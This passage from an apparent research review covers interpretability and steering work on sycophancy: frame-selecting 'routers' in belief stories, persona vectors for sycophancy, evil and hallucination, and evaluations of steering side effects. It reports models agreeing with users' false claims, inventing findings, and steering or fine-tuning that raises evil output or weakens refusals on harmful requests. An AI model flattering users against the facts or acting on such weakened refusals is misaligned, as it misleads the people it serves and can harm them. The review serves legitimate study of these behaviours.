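| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Without the right router, the models tended to give the other frame's colour. Removing the wrong router or eight random directions had little effect.

Copying the belief frame into a question that is already about belief should change nothing, but this control disrupted some of the Qwen models' answers. The control was uninformative in Mistral-7B, which kept its answer 66.7% of the time with the router and 63.3% with a random subspace. Steele and colleagues think the donor sentences put the Qwen models in a slightly unnatural state, and they treat the failure as a minor point about the technique. It is a bigger problem for steering, because most questions a model receives already have the right frame, and an intervention that runs all the time has to leave those answers unchanged.

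### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

The companion paper's larger question comes from linguistics. Phrases such as "in the painting", "yesterday", "Anna believes" and "if things were different" all let us describe an object as having properties it lacks in reality. Formal semantics, which studies meaning with the tools of logic, treats these phrases separately because they permit different inferences. Belief is especially awkward because someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote novels without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although they are the same man.

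The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued instead that all these phrases do the same thing. Each opens a mental space, a small partial world with its own facts, whose objects have counterparts in other spaces. In his view, the puzzle about Twain follows from a general rule that applies beyond belief, the Access Principle, which lets a speaker pick out an object in one space by describing its counterpart in another.

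Steele and colleagues tested which picture fits three models of about 3B parameters. They trained a rank-8 subspace on one type of phrase, such as hypotheticals, and used it unchanged on the others. They report a transfer index:

index = (rate on other types − random rate) / (rate on its own type − random rate)

For example, if the subspace switches 83% of answers on other types and 100% on its own, while a random subspace switches 37%, the index is 0.46/0.63, or 0.73. The index averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.885 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.711 for Falcon3-3B. All three averages are above 0.7, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for calling it one mechanism. The Qwen and Falcon averages are only slightly above it, and their lowest runs fell below it, at 0.67 and 0.66. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

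Some of the transfer could also come from a shared way of carrying colours instead of a shared way of selecting frames, because the training rewarded the subspace for producing the donor's colour. The researchers tested this with a painting whose colour differed from those in the test story. The model then switched to the test story's own painted colour, and gave the donor's colour at most 13% of the time. This supports the router interpretation for paintings, as donors in a different colour did for beliefs in the first paper.

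Steele and colleagues argue that a router shared across phrases is compatible with separate routers for belief and reality, because the sharing is among departures from reality and the separation is between a departure and reality itself. It is still an open question whether two simple departures, such as a belief and a painting, have separate routers. This matters for role-play because, if the shared part means little more than "not reality", it could not by itself make a model choose between a user's belief and a character's.

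Compound phrases seem to have their own routers. In "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the past belief used the same value slot as Alice's present belief, with a transfer of 0.90, compared with 0.03 for a random subspace. But the two beliefs had separate routers, and neither router affected questions about the other belief. The researchers found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting and a painting inside a belief. The belief paper also reports it for beliefs about beliefs, though each half of that result comes from a single model. "Alice might believe" was an exception, because the models mostly ignored "might" and gave the actual colour.

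People often use compound frames in ordinary conversation, such as "My teacher used to think it was Sydney, and I'm starting to agree." A router trained on "Anna believes" might not work on such a sentence, and there are many possible combinations.

Larger models do make errors that look like a wrong choice of frame. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on longer stories with nested beliefs. On questions with four levels of nesting, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a simpler question with fewer levels. The researchers hid paragraphs from the models' attention and found that these errors depended mainly on the paragraph that supported the answer to the simpler question. So the models had selected evidence for the wrong perspective, which is consistent with a faulty router, although the researchers did not look for a value slot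 or a router.

### Averages and learned directions

The companion paper also built a difference-of-means direction for frames in Qwen2.5-3B, using donors with paintings, and compared it with directions learned by DAS.

| Directions copied from the donor | Share of answers switched to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| One difference-of-means direction | 0.583 |
| One learned direction | 0.883 |
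| Two learned directions | 0.967 |
| Four learned directions | 1.000 |

The random direction scored so high because copying at full strength transfers some of the donor's colour whichever direction is used. The useful measure is therefore the margin over the random direction's 0.583, which was zero for the difference of means.

Adding the difference of means as an ordinary steering vector did no better. It switched 48% of answers, while 20 random vectors of the same strength switched between 16% and 58%. A comparison with only one random vector would have been unreliable, since three draws at the same layer gave results from 2% to 57%.

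Subtracting averages failed completely here where a learned subspace succeeded, which suggests that a good pair of contrasting prompts may not be enough to make a frame vector. But the experiment tested only one attribute in one small model and made the change at a single token, so subtracting averages may still work for some frames.

### The colour reported and the colour used

Another experiment in the companion paper examines what a model does with a value after retrieving it. The text gives a cup's colour and a rule that blue and green cups go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. The researchers trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change who gets the cup.

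| Subspace (Qwen2.5-3B) | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |

After the first intervention, the model called a blue cup red and still gave it to Anna. Colour and recipient were less separable in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Pythia-2.8b couldn't apply the rule even without an intervention. Each figure comes from a single training run.

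A steering method could have the same flaw. A model might say "Canberra" after an intervention but then book a flight to Sydney when asked to plan a trip to the capital. Tests that only ask for the capital would miss this, so they should also include questions whose answers depend on which city is the capital. The cup story has only one frame, though, so the experiment does not show whether a router changes both what a model reports and what it reasons with.

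### Whether the model uses these directions itself

DAS searches for any directions that produce the intended answer, so it may find some that work when an experimenter copies them but play no part in the model's ordinary computation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that may use arbitrarily complicated functions of the activations can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, the match was perfect even for language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The problem does not arise in this form for linear methods, as Sutter and colleagues point out, and Steele and colleagues use a linear one.

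Interventions on linear subspaces can still give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction with two components. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is normally inactive. Copying activations along the combined direction lets the variation in the first component activate the second, so the model gives the expected answer through a pathway it never uses on ordinary text.

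Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how readily DAS finds such routes by planting some in four models. The planted routes were inactive on all of the benchmark's prompts. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the kinds of planted route that were easier to detect.

Liu and Chen found almost no sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but they did find it in Qwen2.5-7B when they kept DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. On a grammar task, about 30% of DAS's remaining successes at the final token depended on unusual activity later in the model. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary DAS, which has no such restriction. But Qwen2.5-7B is one of the models in the belief paper, and the router is also at the final token.

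In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) raise a different concern, about the size of learned effects. In one of their examples, copying a single learned direction moved a model's judgement of a film review three times as far as copying the entire state. This is possible because the effects of the parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1 and the learned part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. Training that always rewards a bigger effect will favour parts that move the answer further than the whole does. They therefore propose copying the whole state as the standard of comparison.

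Steele and colleagues used training that rewards a bigger effect and compared their results with random subspaces. Their 100% switching rates therefore show that a router can control the frame, but they don't measure how much the router contributes when nobody intervenes.

A strong effect on the output would not by itself explain why the subspace gives the test story's own colour instead of the donor's, or why it works for one frame and not the other. The removal experiment is even stronger evidence because it adds nothing to the model's state. The wrong router is a fair control in that experiment, since DAS had trained it to affect its own question just as strongly. Together, these results make it likely that OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B use something close to the learned routers on stories like these.

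### From a cup to a user's opinion

Even if the routers are real, sycophancy could have a different cause. The models usually completed the unfinished sentence "The cup is" with the real colour, even with Anna's false belief in the text. Of the prompts in these stories, this is the closest match to the question "What is it?" about Australia's capital, because neither names a frame. The wrong-frame account of sycophancy requires models to answer such questions from the user's belief, so the result is some evidence against it. A user's "I think" might influence the models more than "Anna believes" does, but the stories contain no user, so they can't test this.

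The stories also state the real colour, whereas the model would have to recall "Canberra" from its training. The reality router might trigger that recall, or it might only select between values already in the text.

The base models also complete a narrator's sentence rather than speak for themselves. An assistant that contradicts its user may annoy them, but nobody in the story will be pleased or annoyed by the answer, so these experiments would not reveal any learned tendency to please.

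Even a router that worked perfectly on users would first need a way to recognise which frame a question calls for, as the small classifier in *Mechanist* tries to do. If the reality frame were left on throughout a conversation, the model would presumably answer "Canberra" even when asked what the user thinks.

Long conversations add another difficulty. In one of the companion paper's tests, a story gave two objects different colours in reality and in a painting. The researchers tried to read the colours from the model's activations at a later mention of one object. They could read that object's colours slightly better than the other's, but this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues infer that the model looks up the colour in the text again when it needs to use it. A router trained on two-sentence stories might therefore behave differently when the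 relevant belief is many pages back.

Even the simple task is near the limit of what some of these models can do. The two 7B Qwen models passed the accuracy checks for both the belief and reality questions on only one of five story samples, though the 14B model passed on all five. The much larger models used as assistants separate the frames without error when asked directly, but their internals could not be examined in these experiments.

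The obvious experiment is to train a reality router on stories and use it, unchanged, on factual questions that follow a user's wrong opinion. The questions should be ones the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, so that "Canberra" is available to it. If the router raised accuracy much more than a random subspace did, without harming answers to users who were right, the result would considerably strengthen the wrong-frame account. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this, or to have used such a router in long role-play.

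### The nearest work on users and roles

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied how a user's wrong opinion affects the answer to a multiple-choice science question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion reached the last token of the prompt around layer 12, before the model began to retrieve an answer at layer 17. A small group of attention heads carried the opinion, and switching them off removed most of the sycophantic answers with little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads carried the opinion.

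The opinion arrives early enough that something like a router could act before the model retrieves a value, but the heads themselves seem to carry the value. Probes on their output could recover the answer the user had suggested, so switching the heads off probably removes that answer instead of changing the frame. If so, it should also make the model worse at reporting what users said they believed. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, since they only measured accuracy with and without a wrong opinion.

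They also found that a vague challenge worked differently. When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before, and several others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Because the user offered no alternative, the model could not have mistakenly read a value from the user's frame, so at least this form of sycophancy needs another explanation.

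Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, came closer to changing a perspective on real questions. They kept a wrong answer fixed and varied whether a "verified" source or the user endorsed it. Models followed the source more often than the user. For three models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, they averaged the activations over the words that named the endorser and computed a vector for the difference between source and user, after removing what the two endorsements had in common. Using this vector to make a source look more like a user removed 55% to 61% of the gap in how strongly the models favoured the wrong answer. Steering in the opposite direction made the models follow the user more.

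This vector comes from subtracting averages, the method that failed for paintings in Qwen2.5-3B. It may have done better here because Kumar and Chopra removed the common part first, because they changed every token of the endorsement instead of a single later one, or because their models were much larger. The experiment shows that how a model treats a claim can depend on an internal signal about who made it, though Kumar and Chopra caution that their vector may change more than the speaker's identity. The question is about the world with either endorser, and only the weight given to the endorsement changes, so the vector does not switch the model from the user's belief to reality.

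For role-play, the closest study is *Many Are My Names* (2026). It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, to compare the default Assistant in Gemma-3-4B with four assigned personas. The personas gradually diverge from the Assistant across the model's layers, as features for immersion in the role and for the particular character appear. The Assistant can also return while the model is playing a persona, which suggests that the default role remains available. But the study concerns who is speaking, and a model could change speakers without changing whose beliefs it takes to be true.

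## Persona vectors and the steering of single traits

Most attempts to control sycophancy in assistants are simpler than the experiments on Anna's cup, which changed whose colour a model gave. They use one direction to make every reply more or less sycophantic. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, is the best-known version of this approach. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and studies three main traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Several other groups have since reused its pipeline and measured the side effects.

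### From a description to a vector

The pipeline needs only a written description of a trait. Lambert and two papers that reuse the pipeline, *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), describe the following steps.

1. The researcher names and describes the trait, for example sycophancy as excessive agreeableness and flattery.
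2. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), 40 questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its absence.
3. The model under study answers 20 of the questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. The other 20 questions are kept for testing.
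4. A judge, usually GPT-4.1-mini, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a later use of the pipeline, positive examples need a trait score of at least 50, negative ones a score below 50, and both need at least 50 for coherence.
5. The researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of each response and takes the difference of means between the two sets, at every layer.
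6. The layer where steering has the strongest effect supplies the final vector.

The choice of layer strongly affects how well steering works. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards carelessness at five layers with the same strength. The trait score was 84.4 at layer 20, but 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

The pipeline can also fail before it produces a vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies it to early snapshots of OLMo-3 7B. After 4.2 billion tokens of training, the model's "evil" answers were incoherent, and after 8.4 billion they were coherent but not evil. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so they built the vector from an existing version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral. Steering with that vector made the original model give evil answers.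 So a model may have a usable direction for a trait even when the pipeline fails to find it.

### Turning a trait up and down

Adding more of a vector gradually strengthens its trait. According to Lambert, a model steered towards evil gives slightly less ethical advice at a strength of 0.5, suggests manipulation at 1.5 and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Sycophancy ranges from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery, and hallucination ranges from small inventions to entirely fictional scientific findings.

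Subtracting a vector also reduces its trait, at least by the judge's scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three ordinary assistant models. Trait scores fell from between 4% and 34% to below 6%, and coherence generally stayed above 89%. The exception was hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where the strongest steering cut coherence to 40%.

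Those low starting scores leave little room to show an improvement, so researchers often test suppression on models that they have first prompted or trained to show the trait. This is a reasonable test of the vector, but sycophancy induced by a system prompt may differ from the kind that appears when a user mentions Sydney.

The measured harm from steering depends heavily on the test used. Izawa and colleagues steered two models in both directions along six traits. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the models' written answers had become incoherent. Coherence fell under strong steering in either direction, and sooner when steering added a trait. A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without being able to write a sensible paragraph, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence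 that steering at run time is harmless.

Steering reduces coherence partly because of where it is applied. In each model, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in one layer that contributed strongly to all six traits. Steering only these heads gave a better trade-off between trait and coherence than steering at four other places in 20 of 24 comparisons. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the three heads could reach an average trait score of 60.7 with coherence of at least 80, compared with 17.8 for the usual residual-stream method. Steering the heads was less effective at making Llama hallucinate, scoring 38.5 compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream just after attention.

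Steering hardly changes some traits. At a steering strength of 2, Feng and colleagues raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2, but self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. Dependability stayed near 93 because the model was already dependable. Across 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues similarly found that steering had little effect on traits the models already showed and produced the largest gains in traits such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

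### What a judge's score can establish

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model's scores for the replies. For visible traits, those scores agree well with people's ratings. Feng and colleagues had three experts rate 200 replies without knowing how the model had been steered. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini's scores, and equally well with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If a model scores one set of replies as much more outgoing than another, a human reader would probably agree.

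Agreement about the replies doesn't show that the vector isolates the trait, because the system prompts, questions and rubric all come from the same description. If that description makes sycophancy sound like gushing praise, the pipeline will find a direction for gushing praise and the judge will give high scores to it. Quiet agreement with a false claim could go unmeasured. Even with a better description, a judge that reads a single reply can't detect factual sycophancy.

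A trait score is also hard to interpret without random vectors for comparison, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any. They used gpt-oss-20b to judge replies, including its own, although its scores followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's on a third model.

An average score also doesn't show how much the replies vary. The transferred evil vector gave gpt-oss-20b a mean evil score of 61.6, but most replies must have been either very evil or not evil at all, because the standard deviation was 44.4 and the largest possible for that mean is about 49. Zeng and colleagues report that the model's written reasoning sometimes included a remark that it was heading towards harmful content, after which the model changed direction.

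Results also depend on the choice of test. Feng and colleagues attribute the small rise in self-interest to safety training. But when they steered Llama-3-8B towards the same end of the same personality scale on another benchmark, where it was labelled "antagonistic", the model scored 4.75 out of 5. The two tests used different models, questions and judges, so a low score on one is weak evidence that safety training blocks a trait in general.

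### Predicting a shift and preventing it

Researchers can also use a persona vector for measurement, by projecting the residual stream onto it to find how far the stream extends in that direction. Lambert reports that the projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply. An operator could use this to flag a conversation before the model replies. The hard cases are prompts that bring out flattery without asking for it, since an explicit instruction to flatter is easy to notice without a vector.

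The same measurement works on training data. The researcher compares each training example's activations along the vector with those of the model's own response. Examples with a large difference are likely to shift the trait, and Lambert notes that this method catches some that ordinary content filters miss.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applies persona vectors after training instead. The researchers gave the replies of several fine-tuned models to the original model and projected its activations onto the vectors. Training a model to imitate human replies shifted these activations by 2.4 standard deviations towards impoliteness and 2.1 towards apathy. Two other training methods shifted them by about 0.3 or less on every trait. Because the activations come from the original model, the shifts measure a change in the text and not directly in the trained model's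 internals.

*Persona Vectors* also introduced preventative steering. Suppose a company must fine-tune a model on data that contains a lot of flattery. During training, the company adds the sycophancy vector to the residual stream. Because the vector already makes the model more flattering, training shifts the weights less in that direction. The company then removes the vector before deployment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses the method as a baseline, adding the vector at every token throughout training.

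In a follow-up, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested what else it changed. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with vectors of increasing strength. The table gives the results at the greatest strength. The last column shows the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that succeeded after training on the hallucination data, without and with the vector.

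| Model | Sycophancy score | Hallucination score | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Prevention was only partial, and the hallucination vector changed refusals much more than hallucination. This side effect was not visible in MMLU scores, which varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. It was mostly beneficial, because training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may have counteracted that. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

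Steering a trait at run time can also affect refusals, even when the trait has no obvious connection with safety. When Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, 25.3% of adversarial requests succeeded without steering. The share rose to 29.8% when they made the model more inventive and fell to 20.5% when they made it prefer routine.

### Is a trait content or perspective?

A persona vector sets how strongly a trait shows in the model's output. Despite the name, it doesn't select a person whose beliefs the model then reports. If a user asks what the model thinks of a poem, for example, a sycophancy vector should make the reply more flattering. A router of the kind found in the cup stories would have nothing to select here, because the question doesn't involve a believed colour and a real one.

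A trait can still arguably be treated as a kind of perspective. The vector comes from a model playing a character described in a system prompt. Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to any one answer, so the vector carries no particular value such as "Sydney". In this respect it resembles a router, which changes answers without supplying them.

Results from the three attention heads give this view some support. When Izawa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to show a trait and then switched the heads off, the trait score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. The intervention apparently removed the character's manner and left the model's knowledge intact, which is roughly what an intervention on perspective should do.

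Hallucination is hard to treat as purely a matter of style, because a model that invents a scientific finding changes what it asserts as well as how it says it. Izawa and colleagues also found that when they amplified evil, sycophancy or hallucination, steering the three heads sometimes harmed knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. They conclude that harmful responses involve more than style.

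Separating the two meanings of perspective resolves much of the disagreement. A trait can reasonably count as one ingredient of a role, and researchers have also built vectors for whole roles, but none of these experiments shows that such a vector selects a frame. The cup stories would be a good test. If subtracting a sycophancy vector changes a model's answer to the question about Anna from Anna's colour to the real one, the vector affects frames. If it leaves both answers unchanged but still reduces flattery elsewhere, it is an ordinary trait vector. The test would not show whether the vector also suppresses agreement with users who are right.

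### Combining traits

Users may want several traits at once, such as warmth without flattery. The simplest method is to add vectors together, each with its own strength:

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Feng and colleagues tested combinations of ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. They held the "outgoing" vector at a strength of 1 and varied the "compassionate" one from −1 to 2. The agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1, so the two traits were nearly independent. Other combinations had less even effects. Adding the inventive and outgoing vectors raised extraversion by 1.13 points on a five-point scale but openness by only 0.20, according to Lambert's account of the work.

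They also built a system in which the model chooses the strengths of the vectors at each turn of a conversation. A judge preferred its replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model, but its replies won only 48% to 61% on the depth and relevance of their information. On MMLU questions, the system chose strengths close to zero, so its small effect on MMLU scores is not evidence that the vectors are harmless.

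Zeng and colleagues tested combinations more systematically, steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs of 19 traits, each vector at its maximum strength of 2.5. In 64 pairs, both traits kept a score of at least 50 and lost no more than 20 points compared with steering for each trait alone. In 67 pairs, one trait persisted but weakened the other. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points. All 40 failures involved two traits that the model did not strongly show by default, and a third of such pairs failed.

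Some of those failures may have little to do with incompatible traits. Adding two vectors at full strength usually shifts the model's activations more than adding one, and Izawa and colleagues' results show that large shifts can make text incoherent. Repeating the experiment with the total size of the shift held fixed would help to distinguish failures caused by its size from those caused by conflict between the traits.

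Overlap between vectors also matters when removing a trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives conditions under which subtracting one trait's vector cancels that trait but leaves another in place. This is easiest when the two vectors are unrelated or opposed, and gets harder the more they point the same way. If a model represents flattery and warmth in similar directions, removing only the flattery will be difficult. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a related problem when merging changes to a model's weights. Five personality changes overlapped and weakened one another, though thinning out and rescaling the overlapping parts helped.

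### When steering vectors are unreliable

A vector that works on average may still push many individual answers the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens with the method of Panickssery and colleagues, on which persona vectors are based. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each, and tested them on 500 further multiple-choice questions. Steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other answer for about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

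Two features of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is how closely the differences in activations between paired examples agree in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which points almost the same way as both. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which points in a very different direction from either because most of each difference cancels out. In Braun's data, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst.

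The other feature is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this as

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two sets along the direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. A high d′ means that the sets barely overlap, so a fixed push can carry most examples from one to the other. Both features correlated with larger effects and fewer questions moved the wrong way. As Braun points out, neither correlation proves a cause. A behaviour with a clear direction inside the model might produce good geometry and good steering alike.

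The differences can also agree closely without producing a vector that steers reliably. Braun tried seven formats for the training examples, some of which included an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Instructions made the differences agree much more closely. In the formats without a pre-written answer, ten pairs were enough to reproduce the full vector almost exactly for most behaviours. But these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. Perhaps much of what the pairs shared was the effect of the instruction. Persona vectors also come from instructed responses, so close agreement among those responses may be equally poor evidence that the vector will work. However, Braun tested every vector on questions in the standard format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it.

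Braun concludes that behaviours that steer unreliably are probably too complex for a single fixed vector. But for some of them, a good direction may exist that averaging fails to find. In his measurements of some behaviours that steered badly, the positive and negative examples overlapped along the average difference but separated almost completely along directions found by a trained classifier. In Steele and colleagues' painting experiment, a learned direction also worked better than the average. However, a direction that separates examples well will not necessarily steer well.

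## Whether steering against sycophancy removes deference or agreement in general

A vector that lowers a model's sycophancy score may have made the model defer less to its user or just disagree more often in general. Buchan's dual-stance evaluation can distinguish the two because it also tests whether the model agrees with users who are right.

### Asking from both sides

Buchan wrote 25 pairs of opposed statements. Thirteen pairs are about opinions, such as whether tea is better than coffee, six are about common misconceptions, and six are about "hard facts" such as the shape of the Earth. In each prompt, Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, gave one side as the user's view, and asked for a yes or no. The model answered each prompt 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

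On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, telling one user that tea is better and another that coffee is. Buchan counts these topics as sycophantic. Asking about only one side would have misclassified some topics. When the user preferred books to movies, for example, the model agreed in 90% of its answers, which looks like flattery. But when the user preferred movies, it agreed in only 16%, so its answers apparently just favor books.

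The steering vector was the average layer-8 activation just before the answer when the model went on to disagree, minus the average when it went on to agree. Adding it at a strength of 2 had these effects.

| Statements | Agreement before steering | Reduction in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of the seven sycophantic topics | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| Correct side of the hard facts | 95.7% | 14.3% |

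The vector mostly reduced sycophantic agreement, but it also made the model less willing to confirm that the Earth is round. A test on the false statements alone would not have shown this, because the model agreed with each of them less than 6% of the time before steering.

Elsewhere Buchan gives the loss of correct factual agreement as 20%. The 20% and 14.3% figures appear to cover different sets of facts. Before steering, the model agreed only 55% of the time that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time. The other five facts average exactly 95.7%, the baseline for the 14.3% reduction, so presumably only the 20% figure includes the dinosaur statement. If it does, agreement with that statement must have fallen by about half or more. This is only one statement, but it suggests that steering most harms correct answers the model is unsure of.

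### One push, different effects

Buchan concludes that the vector does not push all answers equally towards "no", because the two groups started with similar rates of agreement and fell by very different amounts. But the rates can be similar even when the model favours "yes" much more strongly in one group than in the other. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "no") are 3 for tea and 10 for the round Earth. The model then says "yes" 95% of the time about tea and 99.995% about the Earth, a difference that 20 trials would barely detect. If steering subtracts 5 from both log-odds, agreement falls to 12% for tea but stays above 99% for the Earth.

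A uniform push could therefore produce much of the pattern in the table. The lower of each topic's two agreement rates predicted how far steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 25 topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. Buchan acknowledges that this measure may reflect how shallow the agreement is rather than how sycophantic it is. On that reading, facts survive steering because the model has high confidence in them, and a correct answer held with low confidence would not survive.

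The vector's effect also depends on the prompt. When Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on three sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without steering, while agreement with three correct facts stayed at 100%. Adding the vector at half its earlier strength then cut factual agreement to 70%, compared with 97% at the same strength with the friend prompt. Each factual figure comes from only 30 answers, but the drop to 70% is a bad sign for using the vector all the time, because factual agreement fell most when there was almost no sycophancy to remove.

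The study also provides little evidence about factual sycophancy as this report defines it. Llama rejected false claims about hard facts even when a friendly user made them. Six of the seven sycophantic topics are matters of taste, and the seventh is whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. Buchan also tried the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

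### Readable but not writable

Buchan next tested whether the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. For each kind, he found the ten directions along which the activations varied most, then measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. Yet the steering vector lay about equally within both sets, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic directions and 33% in the factual ones. Buchan concludes that an experimenter may be able to detect a distinction in a model's activations without being able to change one side of it and leave the other alone.

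The evidence that the model distinguishes sycophantic from factual agreement is weaker than it looks. The sycophantic examples are mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones are about subjects such as vaccines and evolution, so their activations could differ because of the subject rather than the kind of agreement. Random splits don't control for this because they put every subject in both halves. The 54 factual activations also come from only six statements.

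The vector was unlikely to separate the two kinds of agreement, because the contrast used to build it didn't distinguish them. Its examples of agreement included both "yes, tea is better" and "yes, the Earth is round". A fairer attempt would subtract one kind of agreement from the other. Buchan didn't try this, and he limits his conclusion to simple vectors added to the residual stream.

### Separate directions for separate kinds of agreement

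*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used a different contrast and got a more encouraging result. The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple factual statements that the model could reliably answer when asked neutrally. A user might say, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5," and ask what the model thinks. Repeating the 5 is sycophantic agreement, whereas repeating 6 after the user says 6 is genuine agreement. The researchers treated lavish praise for the user, which some responses also contained, as a separate behaviour.

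The researchers computed a direction for each of the three behaviours by taking the average activation at the end of responses that showed it and subtracting the average for all other responses. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction was close to perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

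Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction and divided the change in the target behaviour by the change in the others. For sycophantic agreement, this selectivity ratio averaged 23 in Qwen3-30B, 26 in Qwen3-4B and 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the three behaviours can be steered independently.

These tests can't support that conclusion for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Because the researchers had kept only questions the models knew, the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims and always agreed with true ones. The researchers added the sycophancy vector to see whether agreement with false claims would rise. A vector for agreement in general would also have raised it while leaving genuine agreement unchanged, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum. They tested the genuine-agreement vector by subtracting it, but sycophantic agreement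 was already near zero and could not fall. Buchan criticised tests of false statements for a similar problem.

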